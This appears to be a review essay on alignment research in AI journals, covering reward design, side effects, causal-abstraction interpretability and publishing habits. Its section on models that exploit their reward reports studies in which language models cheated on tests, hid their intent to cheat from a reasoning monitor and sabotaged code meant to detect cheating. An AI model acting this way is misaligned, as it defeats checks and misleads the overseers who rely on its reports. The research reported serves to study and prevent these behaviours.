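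Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and picks a better action, needed the fewest examples. Side effects also fell greatly within 500 questions when the person gave the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions or rejected every action that had a side effect. When the person rejected only severe side effects, the robot did not learn about mild ones. Demonstrations were unreliable, because the robot treated any departure from them as harmful and learned nothing about places the demonstrator never went. Robots also learned well by exploring a simulator that supplied the penalties. Avoiding side effects barely affected performance on the main task.

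When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed floor type from what the robot could represent, feedback no longer helped it much, because it couldn't distinguish a rug from bare floor. Designers who forget to include rugs in the reward function may well also forget to let the robot detect them.

In that case, people can change the room. In a second set of experiments, a simulated user chose among 24 changes, such as moving a vase or covering the rug with a protective sheet. After watching at most five runs, the user found a change that prevented the damage without altering the robot's route. In similar experiments with a car and potholes, the user needed ten runs and succeeded fully only when able to try every available change.

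The feedback method handles only harms that are tolerable, appear immediately and always follow the same action in the same situation. Saisubramanian and colleagues say the order of priorities may have to change for dangerous side effects. All the evidence comes from small simulations. Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, an online collection of reported incidents, is meant to help researchers test such methods on more realistic cases.

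### Where the papers conflict

Silver and Knox disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Silver and colleagues claim that a crude reward can produce great ability, while Knox and colleagues show that it can also direct that ability towards the wrong thing. A car that was extremely good at maximising CARLA's reward would confirm both claims.

Researchers disagree mainly over whether to combine everything people want into one number. Knox and colleagues suggest that designers might express every result of a trip, including injuries, in money. The US Department of Transportation already does this for small risks of death, valuing a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep the task and its side effects separate, partly because time and cleaning bills are measured in different units and partly so that new feedback can't corrupt a reward that already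 works.

Keeping objectives separate has its own problems. If the clean route takes 26 steps and a slack of 4 is too small to allow it, the robot will cross the rug no matter how valuable the rug is. With a large slack, the robot may use it all up to remove a trivial stain, as Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge. Measuring the objectives on a single scale would avoid both mistakes, but only if somebody knew how to weight them. Vamplew and colleagues recommend keeping the objectives separate during training, which postpones the choice of weights. Knox and colleagues point out that someone still has to choose a trade-off before the agent can act.

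Knox's crash test also assumes that some number of safe trips can justify the risk of a crash. An agent that put safety strictly first would reject that assumption and would therefore never drive. People accept small risks every day when they drive, so a single scale fits their preferences better than separate objectives do. Separate objectives make more sense for a household robot whose owner has never considered how much a clean rug is worth.

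### Models that exploit their reward

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where the reward often depends on passing automatic tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported cheating by such models in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). When METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up a program, the model found the answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing. o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a broader set of software tasks. When METR asked it afterwards, ten times, whether the user wanted this behaviour, it answered no each time.

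This is the fourth item on Knox's list, a learnable loophole. A designer can test for one by comparing the score of a run that includes the bad behaviour with the score of the same run without it. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and suspected that designers had removed them by trial and error. That works as long as designers notice the loopholes, which becomes harder as models get better at finding obscure ones. Silver's argument is a reason to expect models to improve at this, since reward can also produce the ability to find loopholes.

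A learned penalty would not easily stop a model from cheating on a test, because cheating raises its main reward, whereas dirtying the rug earns the robot nothing in itself. If the main reward has priority and honest work scores much lower, a model that stopped cheating would lose more reward than the slack allows. Developers would have to give the penalty priority or fix the main reward.

Penalising a model can also teach it to hide misbehaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and others at OpenAI report that a model being trained to program learned to make tests pass without doing the work. When they penalised it for writing about cheating in its reasoning, it learned to leave out its intention to cheat but often kept cheating.

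In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and others, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to behave badly in other situations. For instance, in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. The same reward therefore had different effects depending on what the model had been told about it, which none of the three journal papers considers.

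## A theory of interpretability in JMLR

Two models can give the same answers on every test even though one has learned the intended task and the other has found a loophole. Mechanistic interpretability tries to tell such models apart by working out the algorithm a trained network uses internally. But researchers can easily invent a plausible algorithm that has little to do with the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines when such an account of a network is true. Two months after JMLR published the article, other researchers showed that almost any network matches any algorithm under this definition if it is applied without restrictions.

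### What counts as a faithful account

Researchers can read a neural network's weights, calculate what each neuron does and change any value exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. But a person can't see why a model gave a particular answer just by reading billions of numbers. Geiger and colleagues want to explain a network with a short algorithm in terms that people understand, and they want a way to rule out "just-so" stories with no basis in the network's workings.

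They describe both the network and the proposed algorithm as causal models, like the diagrams of agents' incentives but without decisions or utilities. Each neuron is a variable in the network's model, while the algorithm may have only a handful of variables. The researcher assigns a separate group of neurons to each of the algorithm's variables, with a rule for translating the group's values into the variable's. Some neurons may belong to no group. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on the two always give matching results:

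τ(Solve(L after I)) = Solve(H after ω(I))

Here L is the network, I is an intervention on it, and Solve gives the values of all the variables after an intervention. τ translates those values into the algorithm's terms. H is the algorithm, and ω(I) is the matching intervention on it. Intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

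The article hardly mentions safety. As with Cohen's paper on imitation, the clearest sign of a link to alignment is in the acknowledgements, which list a grant from Open Philanthropy.

### Swapping a value between two runs

The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the values of a group of neurons. While running the network on another input, the base, the researcher overwrites that group's values with the recorded ones and lets the run continue. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compares its output with the network's.

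A tutorial from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network adds x and y to get a partial sum S, keeps z separately as w, and then adds S and w. Suppose two tiny networks, each with two neurons, a and b, always give the right total. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If neuron a holds S, replacing its value in the base run with its value from the source run should give 9 + 3 = 12.

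| | Left-first network | Right-first network |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron a | x + y | x |
| Neuron b | z | y + z |
| Output on the base | 3 + 3 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Output on the source | 9 + 6 = 15 | 4 + 11 = 15 |
| Output on the base, with a from the source | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The swap confirms the hypothesis for the left-first network and refutes it for the right-first one, although their ordinary outputs are indistinguishable.

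The failed swap shows only that neuron a doesn't hold S, which might be stored some other way. But the right-first network doesn't store S in these neurons at all. The inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both give a = 0 and b = 1, although S is 1 for one and 0 for the other.

One successful swap doesn't prove much either. The main example in the JMLR paper is a network that classifies two pairs of shapes as alike if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. Geiger and colleagues set its weights by hand so that it first compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs and 531,441 ways to choose a base input and one source input for each of the two intermediate results. They provide code that checks that the network and the algorithm agree in every case.

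### Values spread over several neurons

In trained networks, a quantity seldom has its own neurons. Suppose that two neurons have the values a = 0.8S − 0.6w and b = 0.6S + 0.8w, and that the output is 0.2a + 1.4b, which always equals S + w. With the same base and source as before, the hypothesis predicts an output of 12, but swapping a gives 6.6 and swapping b gives 14.4, so neither neuron alone holds S. If the researcher first rotates the axes so that S and w become separate coordinates, then swaps S and rotates back, the result is a = 5.4 and b = 7.8, and the output is 12.

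Geiger and colleagues call a reversible change of coordinates like this a bijective translation. The standard way to find one is distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It adjusts a rotation by gradient descent until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. In a network trained on the shapes task, they found no grouping of individual neurons that matched the algorithm, but they did find a match after rotating the coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied the method to the language model Alpaca, using a version that also learns how many dimensions each variable needs.

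The search has to start from a proposed algorithm, so it can test whether a model uses a particular loophole, but it won't find one that nobody has thought of.

### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If x, y and z are random digits from 0 to 9, swapping neuron a in the right-first network gives the predicted total only when the base and source have the same y, so its accuracy is 10%.

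The JMLR article treats this as one case of a more general score with three adjustable parts: how to measure the similarity of two results, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarise the comparisons. The right-first network's error is 3.3 on average and 9 at worst. If every test input had y = 2, its accuracy would be 100%, and a researcher would accept a false hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices to the user because safety may require a perfectly faithful account for some inputs but not others.

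An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know which inputs it was measured on. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides the inputs into regions that an interpretation explains well or poorly, and looks for what distinguishes them, instead of giving a single figure. In the right-first network, for instance, the hypothesis holds perfectly among inputs that have the same y.

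### Other methods in the same terms

Much of the article translates existing methods into this language. Activation patching is the simplest case, because researchers mostly use the term for interchange interventions. Some also use it for deleting values or adding new ones, so Geiger and colleagues suggest using "activation patching" for any change to a network's internal values and "interchange intervention" only for swaps.

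Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen part of the network. In the left-first network, changing the input from (1, 2, 3) to (4, 5, 6) raises the output by 9. Changing only neuron a to its new value raises the output by 6, which is the indirect effect. Changing the input while holding a at its old value raises the output by 3, which is the direct effect. If a carried the whole effect, the algorithm would be a chain from the input to a to the output, so mediation analysis tests an algorithm with three variables.

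A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable. One small network encodes the activity and another decodes it. If the decoder recovered the original activity perfectly, the two networks would form a bijective translation, as the rotation did, and researchers could swap features between runs. In practice the recovery is never perfect, so any account built on the features is approximate. Because the autoencoder is trained without a proposed algorithm, researchers also have to test what each feature does.

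In concept erasure, researchers remove the information about a concept from a network and see what it can no longer do. Erasing "dog", for example, should spoil its captions for pictures of dogs without affecting its other captions. The matching algorithm has an input, an output and a switch. It does what the network does when the switch is off and makes the expected mistakes when the switch is on. Geiger and colleagues point out that concept erasure can show that a network uses a concept, but not how.

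Translating a method into the language of causal abstraction doesn't make it informative, because an algorithm that copies all of the network's behaviour still explains very little. But the translation does make it easier to see how weak the claims behind some methods are. It also distinguishes controlling a model from understanding it. Researchers can often steer a model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal activity, but this may push the network into states that no input would produce, so successful steering doesn't show how the model normally reasons.

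### Any algorithm in any network

Many interpretability researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store concepts along straight directions. If it is true, rotations are enough to find those concepts. Geiger and colleagues thought the hypothesis too restrictive to build into the theory, partly because some small networks store sequences in a way that no rotation can untangle. Their definition therefore allows any reversible translation.

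Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted translations, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, provided a few conditions hold. The inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must preserve all the information about the input and must have some state that leads to each possible output. The network also needs enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

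Roughly, the proof works because the translation can act as a lookup table. Every input leaves a different trace in the network, so the translation can identify which inputs went into a swap and then pick an internal state that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The theorem doesn't apply to the right-first network because that network discards information. Real language models probably aren't exempt for this reason, since Sutter and colleagues also prove that a randomly initialised transformer, the standard design for language models, almost surely keeps every input distinct if one ignores rounding.

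Their experiments go further than the theorem, because they include networks that can't do the task. One task is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues got 100% accuracy on language models with random weights when they used a flexible non-linear translation. A model that has learned nothing can't be carrying out the algorithm, so the accuracy must have come from the translation. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

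On a version of the shapes task that used lists of numbers instead of shapes, earlier tests with rotations had found the intermediate results mainly in the network's early layers. With non-linear translations, every layer matched almost perfectly, so this difference between layers disappeared.

Researchers who allow only rotations may miss whatever the network stores in other ways, but a match is meaningless if they allow any transformation at all. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes.

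### Implementing and explaining

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They compare it to older objections by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough definitions, almost any physical object runs almost any program. They are willing to say that a network implements every algorithm in this minimal sense, but deny that every such algorithm is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training.

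The evidence partly supports them. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. Huang and others, whom Geiger and colleagues cite, found that variables identified with linear translations helped predict how a model would handle variations of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars. But the flexible translations did work on new sentences made from familiar names, so the outcome depends on how unfamiliar the new inputs are.

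The reply also says that even multi-layered networks could not learn the required translations, but this was true for only one of the three algorithms for the equality task, where accuracy stayed near 50%. For the other two, the same kind of translation worked almost perfectly.

A harder case for the reply resembles one of its own examples. Suppose a third adding network has a neuron t that holds x + y + z and feeds directly into the output, and a neuron u that holds z and has no outgoing connections. A linear translation can define w as u and S as t − u. Swapping the value of S from the input (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3) then gives t = 9 + 3 = 12, as the two-step hypothesis predicts. The network never uses a partial sum, but testing new numbers won't reveal this because the swap works for all of them. Deleting u would reveal it, because the output wouldn't change.

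Geiger and colleagues would call this an implementation but probably not a good explanation. They think an algorithm is a better guide when the network stores the algorithm's variables in ways native to how the network works, though they don't say how to recognise such ways in general.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Parasite Features* that restricting researchers to linear translations doesn't solve the problem either. They imagine a language model that uses "is" and "are" correctly. One direction in the model's internal activity controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

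Suppose "The man next to the counter" puts the model at −1 on the new neuron, which records gender, and at −0.5 on the verb direction, where negative means singular. "The woman next to the counter" puts it at +1 and −0.5. A researcher chooses the direction halfway between the two axes and replaces the first phrase's value along it with the second's. This moves the model by +1 along each axis, so the verb direction goes from −0.5 to +0.5 and the model writes "are". The subject's gender seems to control the verb, although the new neuron has no effect on anything.

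In this toy case, running the model without intervening reveals the mistake, because the model writes "is" after the woman's sentence. Real models have some directions that separate inputs and other, unrelated directions that steer outputs, and alignment search can join the two even though nobody has added a decoy neuron. Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, where linear translations were slightly more flexible than rotations.

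Several of the JMLR authors had answered a similar objection in 2024, arguing that an intervention may legitimately use directions that the network ignores. That is reasonable for controlling a model, but researchers who want to learn how it works need both a high swap accuracy and a check of what happens when they remove the parts they have identified.

### What the longer article added

The same group's conference papers each focus on one method. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), for example, introduces a way to train a network to have a chosen causal structure, and uses minimal notation and a short definition of abstraction. The JMLR article is 64 pages long, with about 25 pages developing the theory and 16 translating other methods into its terms. It reports no new experiments on trained networks.

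Some of the extra theory is needed because an ordinary intervention fixes a variable at a value, while a swap in rotated coordinates fixes a combination of neurons and leaves the rest free. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a broader kind of intervention that can depend on what it replaces, such as setting the tens digit of a number to 7 and keeping the other digits. Many such operations are hard to interpret, so they pick out families that behave like ordinary interventions. In these families, changes to different targets must give the same result in either order, and a second change to the same target must override the first. Setting digits meets both conditions, but flipping a switch fails the second because flipping it again restores the original position.

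They prove that every bijective translation produces a well-behaved family of this kind, so the swaps in alignment search have the same theoretical justification as ordinary interventions. Other parts of the paper are less useful for studying networks. One example applies the theory to a sorting algorithm with infinitely many variables, mainly to show that the theory covers such cases.

The review process also seems to have changed the article. JMLR received it in January 2023, the same month that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) posted the preprint, and published it 28 months later. The part on sparse autoencoders relies on papers from the autumn of 2023, so the authors must have added it during review. They thank one reviewer, Sander Beckers, for improving the work. Beckers had helped develop the earlier definition of abstraction that the article generalises. A conference schedule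 would hardly have left time for these revisions, and the preprint meant that other researchers didn't have to wait for the result.

### Use in 2026

The definitions have become standard vocabulary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, includes causal abstraction among the field's mathematical foundations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) builds on the idea to compare explanations of different networks.

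Theorists have extended the definitions. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) defines a weaker relation that must hold only for the states involved in swaps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) uses bijective translations to carry an abstraction from one description of a network to another. It points out that even if a network and an algorithm agree under every matching intervention, this may not reveal where the network represents each variable.

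Other papers improve the tests. *PLOT* (2026) locates an algorithm's variables with optimal transport, a mathematical technique for finding the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) develops statistical guarantees for claims based on interventions. These guarantees hold even if the researcher decides during the experiment what to test next and when to stop. They account for chance errors in an accuracy figure, but a parasite feature could still pass, because swapping it does change the output.

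*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the accuracy score for using only the algorithm's final output and ignoring its variables and the connections between them. This is a fair criticism of the score, but less so of the JMLR definition, which also requires the intermediate values to match.

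## Why alignment researchers seldom publish in these journals

Many alignment researchers would have reasons not to publish in AIJ, JAIR or JMLR even if reviews were quick. Long delays, like the 28 months that Geiger's article spent at JMLR, are another possible reason, but authors caused some of the longest delays themselves.

### Counting the papers

Nobody seems to have published a count of alignment papers that separates out these three journals. The closest attempt dates from 2020, when Riedel and Deibel, in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, tried to list everything that 17 organisations with an interest in safety had written for formal review since 2016. The organisations included DeepMind, OpenAI and several university centres, and the list came to about 360 items. (TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution.)

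Riedel and Deibel's test for inclusion is close to the narrow sense of safety work. They include a paper if concern about transformative AI directly motivated it, even if the text never mentions the subject, and exclude it if its authors would probably have written it anyway. They admit that judging motives is subjective, but they do it to avoid penalising authors who leave transformative AI out of their papers for the sake of appearances.

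They sorted the items into journal articles, conference papers, manuscripts and so on, but reported no totals for individual journals. Of the papers described so far, only the 2018 forecasting survey is from those years and clearly passes the test. There are probably others, but even ten would be less than 3% of the list.

Technical papers from the safety organisations fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, and most of the drop was in conference papers. Riedel and Deibel couldn't explain it, though they suspected the pandemic and gaps in their own data. The number of technical blog posts they found rose from 125 to 161 over the same period.

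Two years later, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, assembled a much larger collection, which included informal writing.

| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Blogs and personal websites | 1,326 |
| Preprints on arXiv | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Newsletter summaries | 420 |
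| Other full-length manuscripts | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

The only journal the table lists separately is Distill, a machine learning web journal, with 49 articles. The table classifies each text by where it was found, so a JAIR paper that was also on arXiv would count as a preprint. It also exaggerates the Forum's dominance, because a post can be a few paragraphs long.

Both counts probably understate the journals' share, because some of the manuscripts they include will eventually become journal articles, which can take years. Riedel and Deibel date a preprint by its first appearance and change the date if a journal later publishes it. Their database dates *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a philosophy paper by Levinstein and Soares, to 2020, although it was available by 2017. Accounting for this delay could raise the journals' share somewhat, but they would still be marginal.

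### Where the time went

Six of the papers described earlier were public well before a journal published them. The last three columns are in months.

| Paper | Journal | Public | Submitted | Published | Before submission | At the journal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting survey of 2016 | JAIR | May 2017 | – | July 2018 | – | – | 14 |
| Forecasting survey of 2023 | JAIR | January 2024 | May 2025 | October 2025 | 16 | 5 | 21 |
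| Containment | JAIR | July 2016 | June 2020 | January 2021 | 47 | 7 | 54 |
| Imitation learning | JMLR | February 2021 | June 2021 | October 2022 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Causal abstraction | JMLR | January 2023 | January 2023 | May 2025 | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| *Discovering Agents* | AIJ | August 2022 | – | 2023 | – | – | 5–16 |

The containment paper took four and a half years to be published, the longest of the six, but nearly four of those years passed before Alfonseca and colleagues submitted it to JAIR. The two JAIR papers with known submission dates took 75 months combined, and 63 of those came before submission. The authors may have spent some of that time revising or trying other venues.

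JAIR accepted the 2023 survey only 90 days after receiving it. That figure may make the review look slightly faster than it was, because the May 2025 submission date that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) give could be for a resubmission.

JMLR itself accounted for much more of the delay. But García and Fernández's survey had taken 20 months there a decade earlier, so the journal doesn't seem to have handled alignment papers unusually slowly.

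### How slow the journals are

JAIR's figures for 2025 agree with the table. A paper that passed the initial screening waited an average of 141 days for its first decision, longer than the "approximately three months" that JAIR's website still gives for reviews. The expected time to acceptance, allowing for one possible revision, was 41.7 weeks. The editors warn of delays when a paper is long, when few people are qualified to review it, or when it arrives while the big conferences are reviewing. A theoretical alignment paper could easily meet all three conditions.

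JMLR is slower. *Retrospectives from 20 Years of JMLR* (Pedregosa, Maharaj and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 2021 the median wait for first reviews was 187 days, excluding papers that editors rejected without review. JMLR depends on volunteers, and submissions have grown faster than the number of people to handle them. The average action editor had 4.5 submissions in 2010 and 11.7 in 2020. Over roughly the same period, the acceptance rate fell from 33% (in 2007) to 17%.

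Conferences are faster than journals, but by less than their reputation suggests. *2024 TMLR Annual Report* (Cho, Kamath and colleagues, 2024) puts the time to a decision at 126 days for NeurIPS 2024, only about two weeks less than JAIR's time to a first decision. It gives over 200 days for JMLR, perhaps because that figure includes the editor's recommendation as well as the reviews. The main advantage of a conference is its fixed decision date, since a journal's first decision may lead to another round of review of unknown length.

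All six papers in the table were public by submission or soon after, so waiting a year or two for journal publication did little to slow the spread of their ideas. The delay mattered more for the forecasting survey than for the theorems, because the survey's answers were already two years old when JAIR published it.

The containment paper is evidence that researchers can benefit from publishing in a journal even after a long delay. CSER noted that versions had existed since at least 2016 but the paper got a lot of press attention only after JAIR published it. The theorem had not changed, so the journal's name probably explains much of the increase in attention.

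A journal's slowness hurts doctoral students who need publications before graduating and researchers who want a reviewer's advice while still working on the problem. Most others can post a preprint first and then submit. Slowness can't explain why so few then submit to JAIR, where the journal accounted for five months of one paper's delay and seven months of another's.

### Careers and employers

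Computer scientists build careers mainly on conference papers. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2021 that almost nothing else counted in the hiring processes Shimi knew of, except perhaps having at least one journal paper. A researcher who can publish a strong result at NeurIPS therefore has little reason to spend another year turning it into a JMLR article.

The success of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in 2022 as part of the JMLR family, suggests that researchers don't avoid journals in general. TMLR published about 908 papers in 2024, while JMLR published 290 in 2021. According to Cho and colleagues, TMLR's median time to a decision was 97 days for conference-length papers and 113 for longer ones, and its editors accepted about half of all submissions. TMLR has also arranged for some of its authors to present at ICLR, another leading machine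 learning conference. Authors evidently will choose a journal that is fast, fairly likely to accept them and connected to a conference, though these figures don't show which of these attracts them most.

Prestige explains how researchers choose between conferences and journals better than it explains why they post on the Alignment Forum. Posting there doesn't get anyone a university job, yet Kirchner and colleagues found three times as many Forum posts as alignment preprints. Many people who write about alignment are apparently not doing it to get an academic job in computer science.

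Alignment researchers' employers may not mind that they seldom publish in these journals. Shimi observed that none of the big alignment organisations was explicitly pushing its staff to publish, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, kept its research private by default. Companies need journals even less, since their researchers can reach readers through preprints and the company's own website. Companies' publishing habits matter a lot because DeepMind and OpenAI were among the four largest contributors of technical work in Riedel and Deibel's database.

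But company researchers do sometimes publish in these journals. DeepMind staff wrote *Reward is enough* and most of *Discovering Agents*, both in AIJ, and Knox's study of driving rewards came mostly from Bosch. Working for a company doesn't prevent researchers from publishing in a journal, but it removes the pressure to do so, just as working for a nonprofit such as MIRI does.

Some universities do press researchers to publish in indexed journals. TMLR's editors report that authors asked them to register the journal with Scopus and Web of Science, two commercial indexes, because their institutions might not otherwise count the publications. The editors recalled that these institutions included universities in Europe and South America. This may partly explain why researchers in Madrid published a survey of safe reinforcement learning in JMLR and helped write the containment paper in JAIR.

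### Reviewers and unfinished ideas

Some alignment work is hard to publish in any established venue. In 2021 researchers gave these examples: *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which introduced mesa-optimizers; *Logical Induction*, which presents a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them; and *AI safety via debate*, which proposes having AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

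A possible reason is that the field's ideas are not yet precise enough for a journal. Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort alignment writing into five groups by similarity. Work on foundations, values and governance tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, and applied work on training agents and language models tended to appear as preprints. They report that some researchers call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it has not settled on a shared approach. A reviewer can check a proof or rerun an experiment, but has no agreed way to judge an argument about what goals a future system might have.

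A few people's publishing habits also affect the pattern. Foundations was the largest group, with 988 items, and its five most prolific authors wrote or co-wrote up to 444 of them. If those five had preferred journals, the publication record for theoretical work might look quite different.

*Risks from Learned Optimization* is mostly conceptual, so informality can explain why it would be hard to publish in these journals. *Logical Induction* is full of theorems, so the more likely obstacle is that few reviewers would know why they matter. JAIR's editors say they often reject papers without review if the results don't seem important to the AI community as a whole, and an editor unfamiliar with the problem may well consider its solution unimportant.

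Cohen's work shows how authors can avoid this. The Alignment Forum post called it a solution to the inner alignment problem, while the JMLR abstract described it as a result about imitation learning. Reviewers could therefore assess it without an opinion on treacherous machines, but they also had no reason to ask whether it would help with such machines, which was the main question on the Forum.

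Journals could in principle handle unfamiliar work better than conferences do, because an action editor can choose reviewers to suit the paper. It is hard to think of anyone better suited to Geiger's article than Beckers. But the editor has to know whom to ask, and JMLR had only 133 action editors for all of machine learning in 2021. An alignment paper that doesn't overlap with an established subject such as causality may not reach an editor who knows suitable reviewers.

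Incentives seem to best explain why experimental alignment work seldom appears in these journals, since conferences accept and reward it. For theoretical work, the lack of suitable reviewers matters more, and it discourages even authors who would be willing to wait for a journal's decision.

### The 2021 debate

In January 2021, Shimi proposed a new journal in an Alignment Forum post, *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*. Shimi argued that conference reviewers gave useful comments, but rarely on whether a paper would help align AI. Preprints and Forum posts seldom received detailed criticism. The most careful reviewing happened in private Google documents, where readers couldn't see it and newcomers without connections couldn't get it. Good papers were also scattered, so people followed a few authors they already knew and missed new ideas.

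The proposed journal would be free to read and have an editor from each large lab. At least one reviewer of each paper would come from a different part of the field. Authors would explain why their work was useful for alignment and discuss separately whether publishing it could be dangerous. The journal would publish signed reviews. Shimi thought anonymity was impossible anyway in such a small field, having learned as a doctoral student to recognise most of the reviewers who knew the subject well.

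Most of the objections were about status. *Idea*, an earlier post, proposed an open-access safety journal, and a commenter replied that it would be worthwhile only if it became respectable. Otherwise, AI researchers might come to see safety as the fringe field that publishes there. Commenters in 2021 cited as an example a journal of artificial general intelligence that had published some safety work. One had heard safety researchers say that a paper in it was probably not worth reading.

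Another commenter worried that a separate alignment journal would reduce researchers' contact with the rest of AI and be too narrow to help their careers much. Shimi answered that the journal could take extended versions of conference papers, so authors could publish in both.

A more unusual objection was that prestige tends to drive alignment researchers away from a topic. Researchers motivated by catastrophic risk often choose a topic because universities neglect it. Once the topic becomes respectable, universities will study it without them, and they move on to another neglected one. If this is right, a journal would always be trying to give prestige to work that researchers chose partly because it had none. The argument goes too far, since a researcher can pick a neglected topic and still want other people to take it seriously.

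Some doubted that peer review would supply the feedback Shimi wanted. One commenter wrote that reviewers mostly check quality, whereas the most valuable comments suggest combining an idea with another to get something new. A physicist reported that peer reviewers' only useful contribution had been to spot a typo in an equation, but became more sympathetic after hearing that peer review worked better in other fields.

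### A forecast about JMLR and JAIR

The most specific reply came from a commenter the others call Ryan, apparently Ryan Carey, who later criticised *Discovering Agents*. Ryan thought a new journal would be a bad idea for the moment because established venues were becoming more open to safety research. Several conferences had added a safety keyword, so authors could expect reviewers who were on average neutral or mildly sympathetic. Authors whose papers were accepted would become reviewers the following year, making acceptance easier for the next group. Ryan expected JMLR and JAIR to follow "probably soon". Authors felt some pressure to write more conventional papers, but Ryan considered this "an acceptable cost for being in a high-prestige field".

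Ryan expected the case for a new journal to improve within one and a half to three years, and would support one when most of these conditions held:

- The field publishes three to ten times as many papers a year as causal inference did in 2021.
- About six well-placed professors who care about alignment want to edit the journal.
- More than 20 great papers a year can't get into the top AI journals.
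- The chance that another group will start a worse journal within three years is above 20%.

Ryan estimated that about two great papers a year were being shut out in 2021. If that was right, rejection was a minor cause of the journals' small share. Accepting both would have given JMLR and JAIR only two more papers from a field that produced dozens. The estimate is a guess, though, and an outsider can't easily improve on it, because journals don't publish lists of rejected papers and authors who expect a rejection don't submit.

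The forecast about JMLR and JAIR was at best half right. JMLR published Cohen's paper in 2022 and Geiger's in 2025. JAIR published the survey by Zhang and colleagues later in 2021, the study of side effects in 2022 and the big forecasting survey in 2025. So the journals were willing to take such work, including some with a fair amount of theory. But these are very few papers, even if as many again have gone unmentioned, given that JMLR alone was publishing more than 250 a year. AIJ, which Ryan didn't mention, did at least as well, publishing *Discovering Agents*, its companion on causal games and the paper on driving rewards in 2023.

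The mechanism that Ryan described also works better at conferences than at journals. A conference needs thousands of reviewers at once and recruits many of them from recent authors, so a growing group of safety researchers soon ends up reviewing papers in its own field. At a journal, editors choose reviewers for each paper from the people they know, and a few alignment papers a year won't change that pool.

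Theory did not become easy to publish elsewhere either. About two years after the end of Ryan's window, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) announced a new journal for foundational work in *An alignment journal coming soon*. They argued that some kinds of alignment research still lacked suitable reviewers and that existing venues moved too slowly. (Riedel had built the 2020 database.) The journal's founders have an interest in finding a gap, but Shimi had described the same one five years earlier, which suggests that conferences had opened up mainly to experimental work.

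### If safe reinforcement learning counts

The discussion above uses the narrow sense of safety work. In the wide sense, the journals can look central because of papers such as JMLR's 2015 survey and Chow's work on rare disasters. Robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or someone tampers with them, is an ordinary subject for a machine learning journal.

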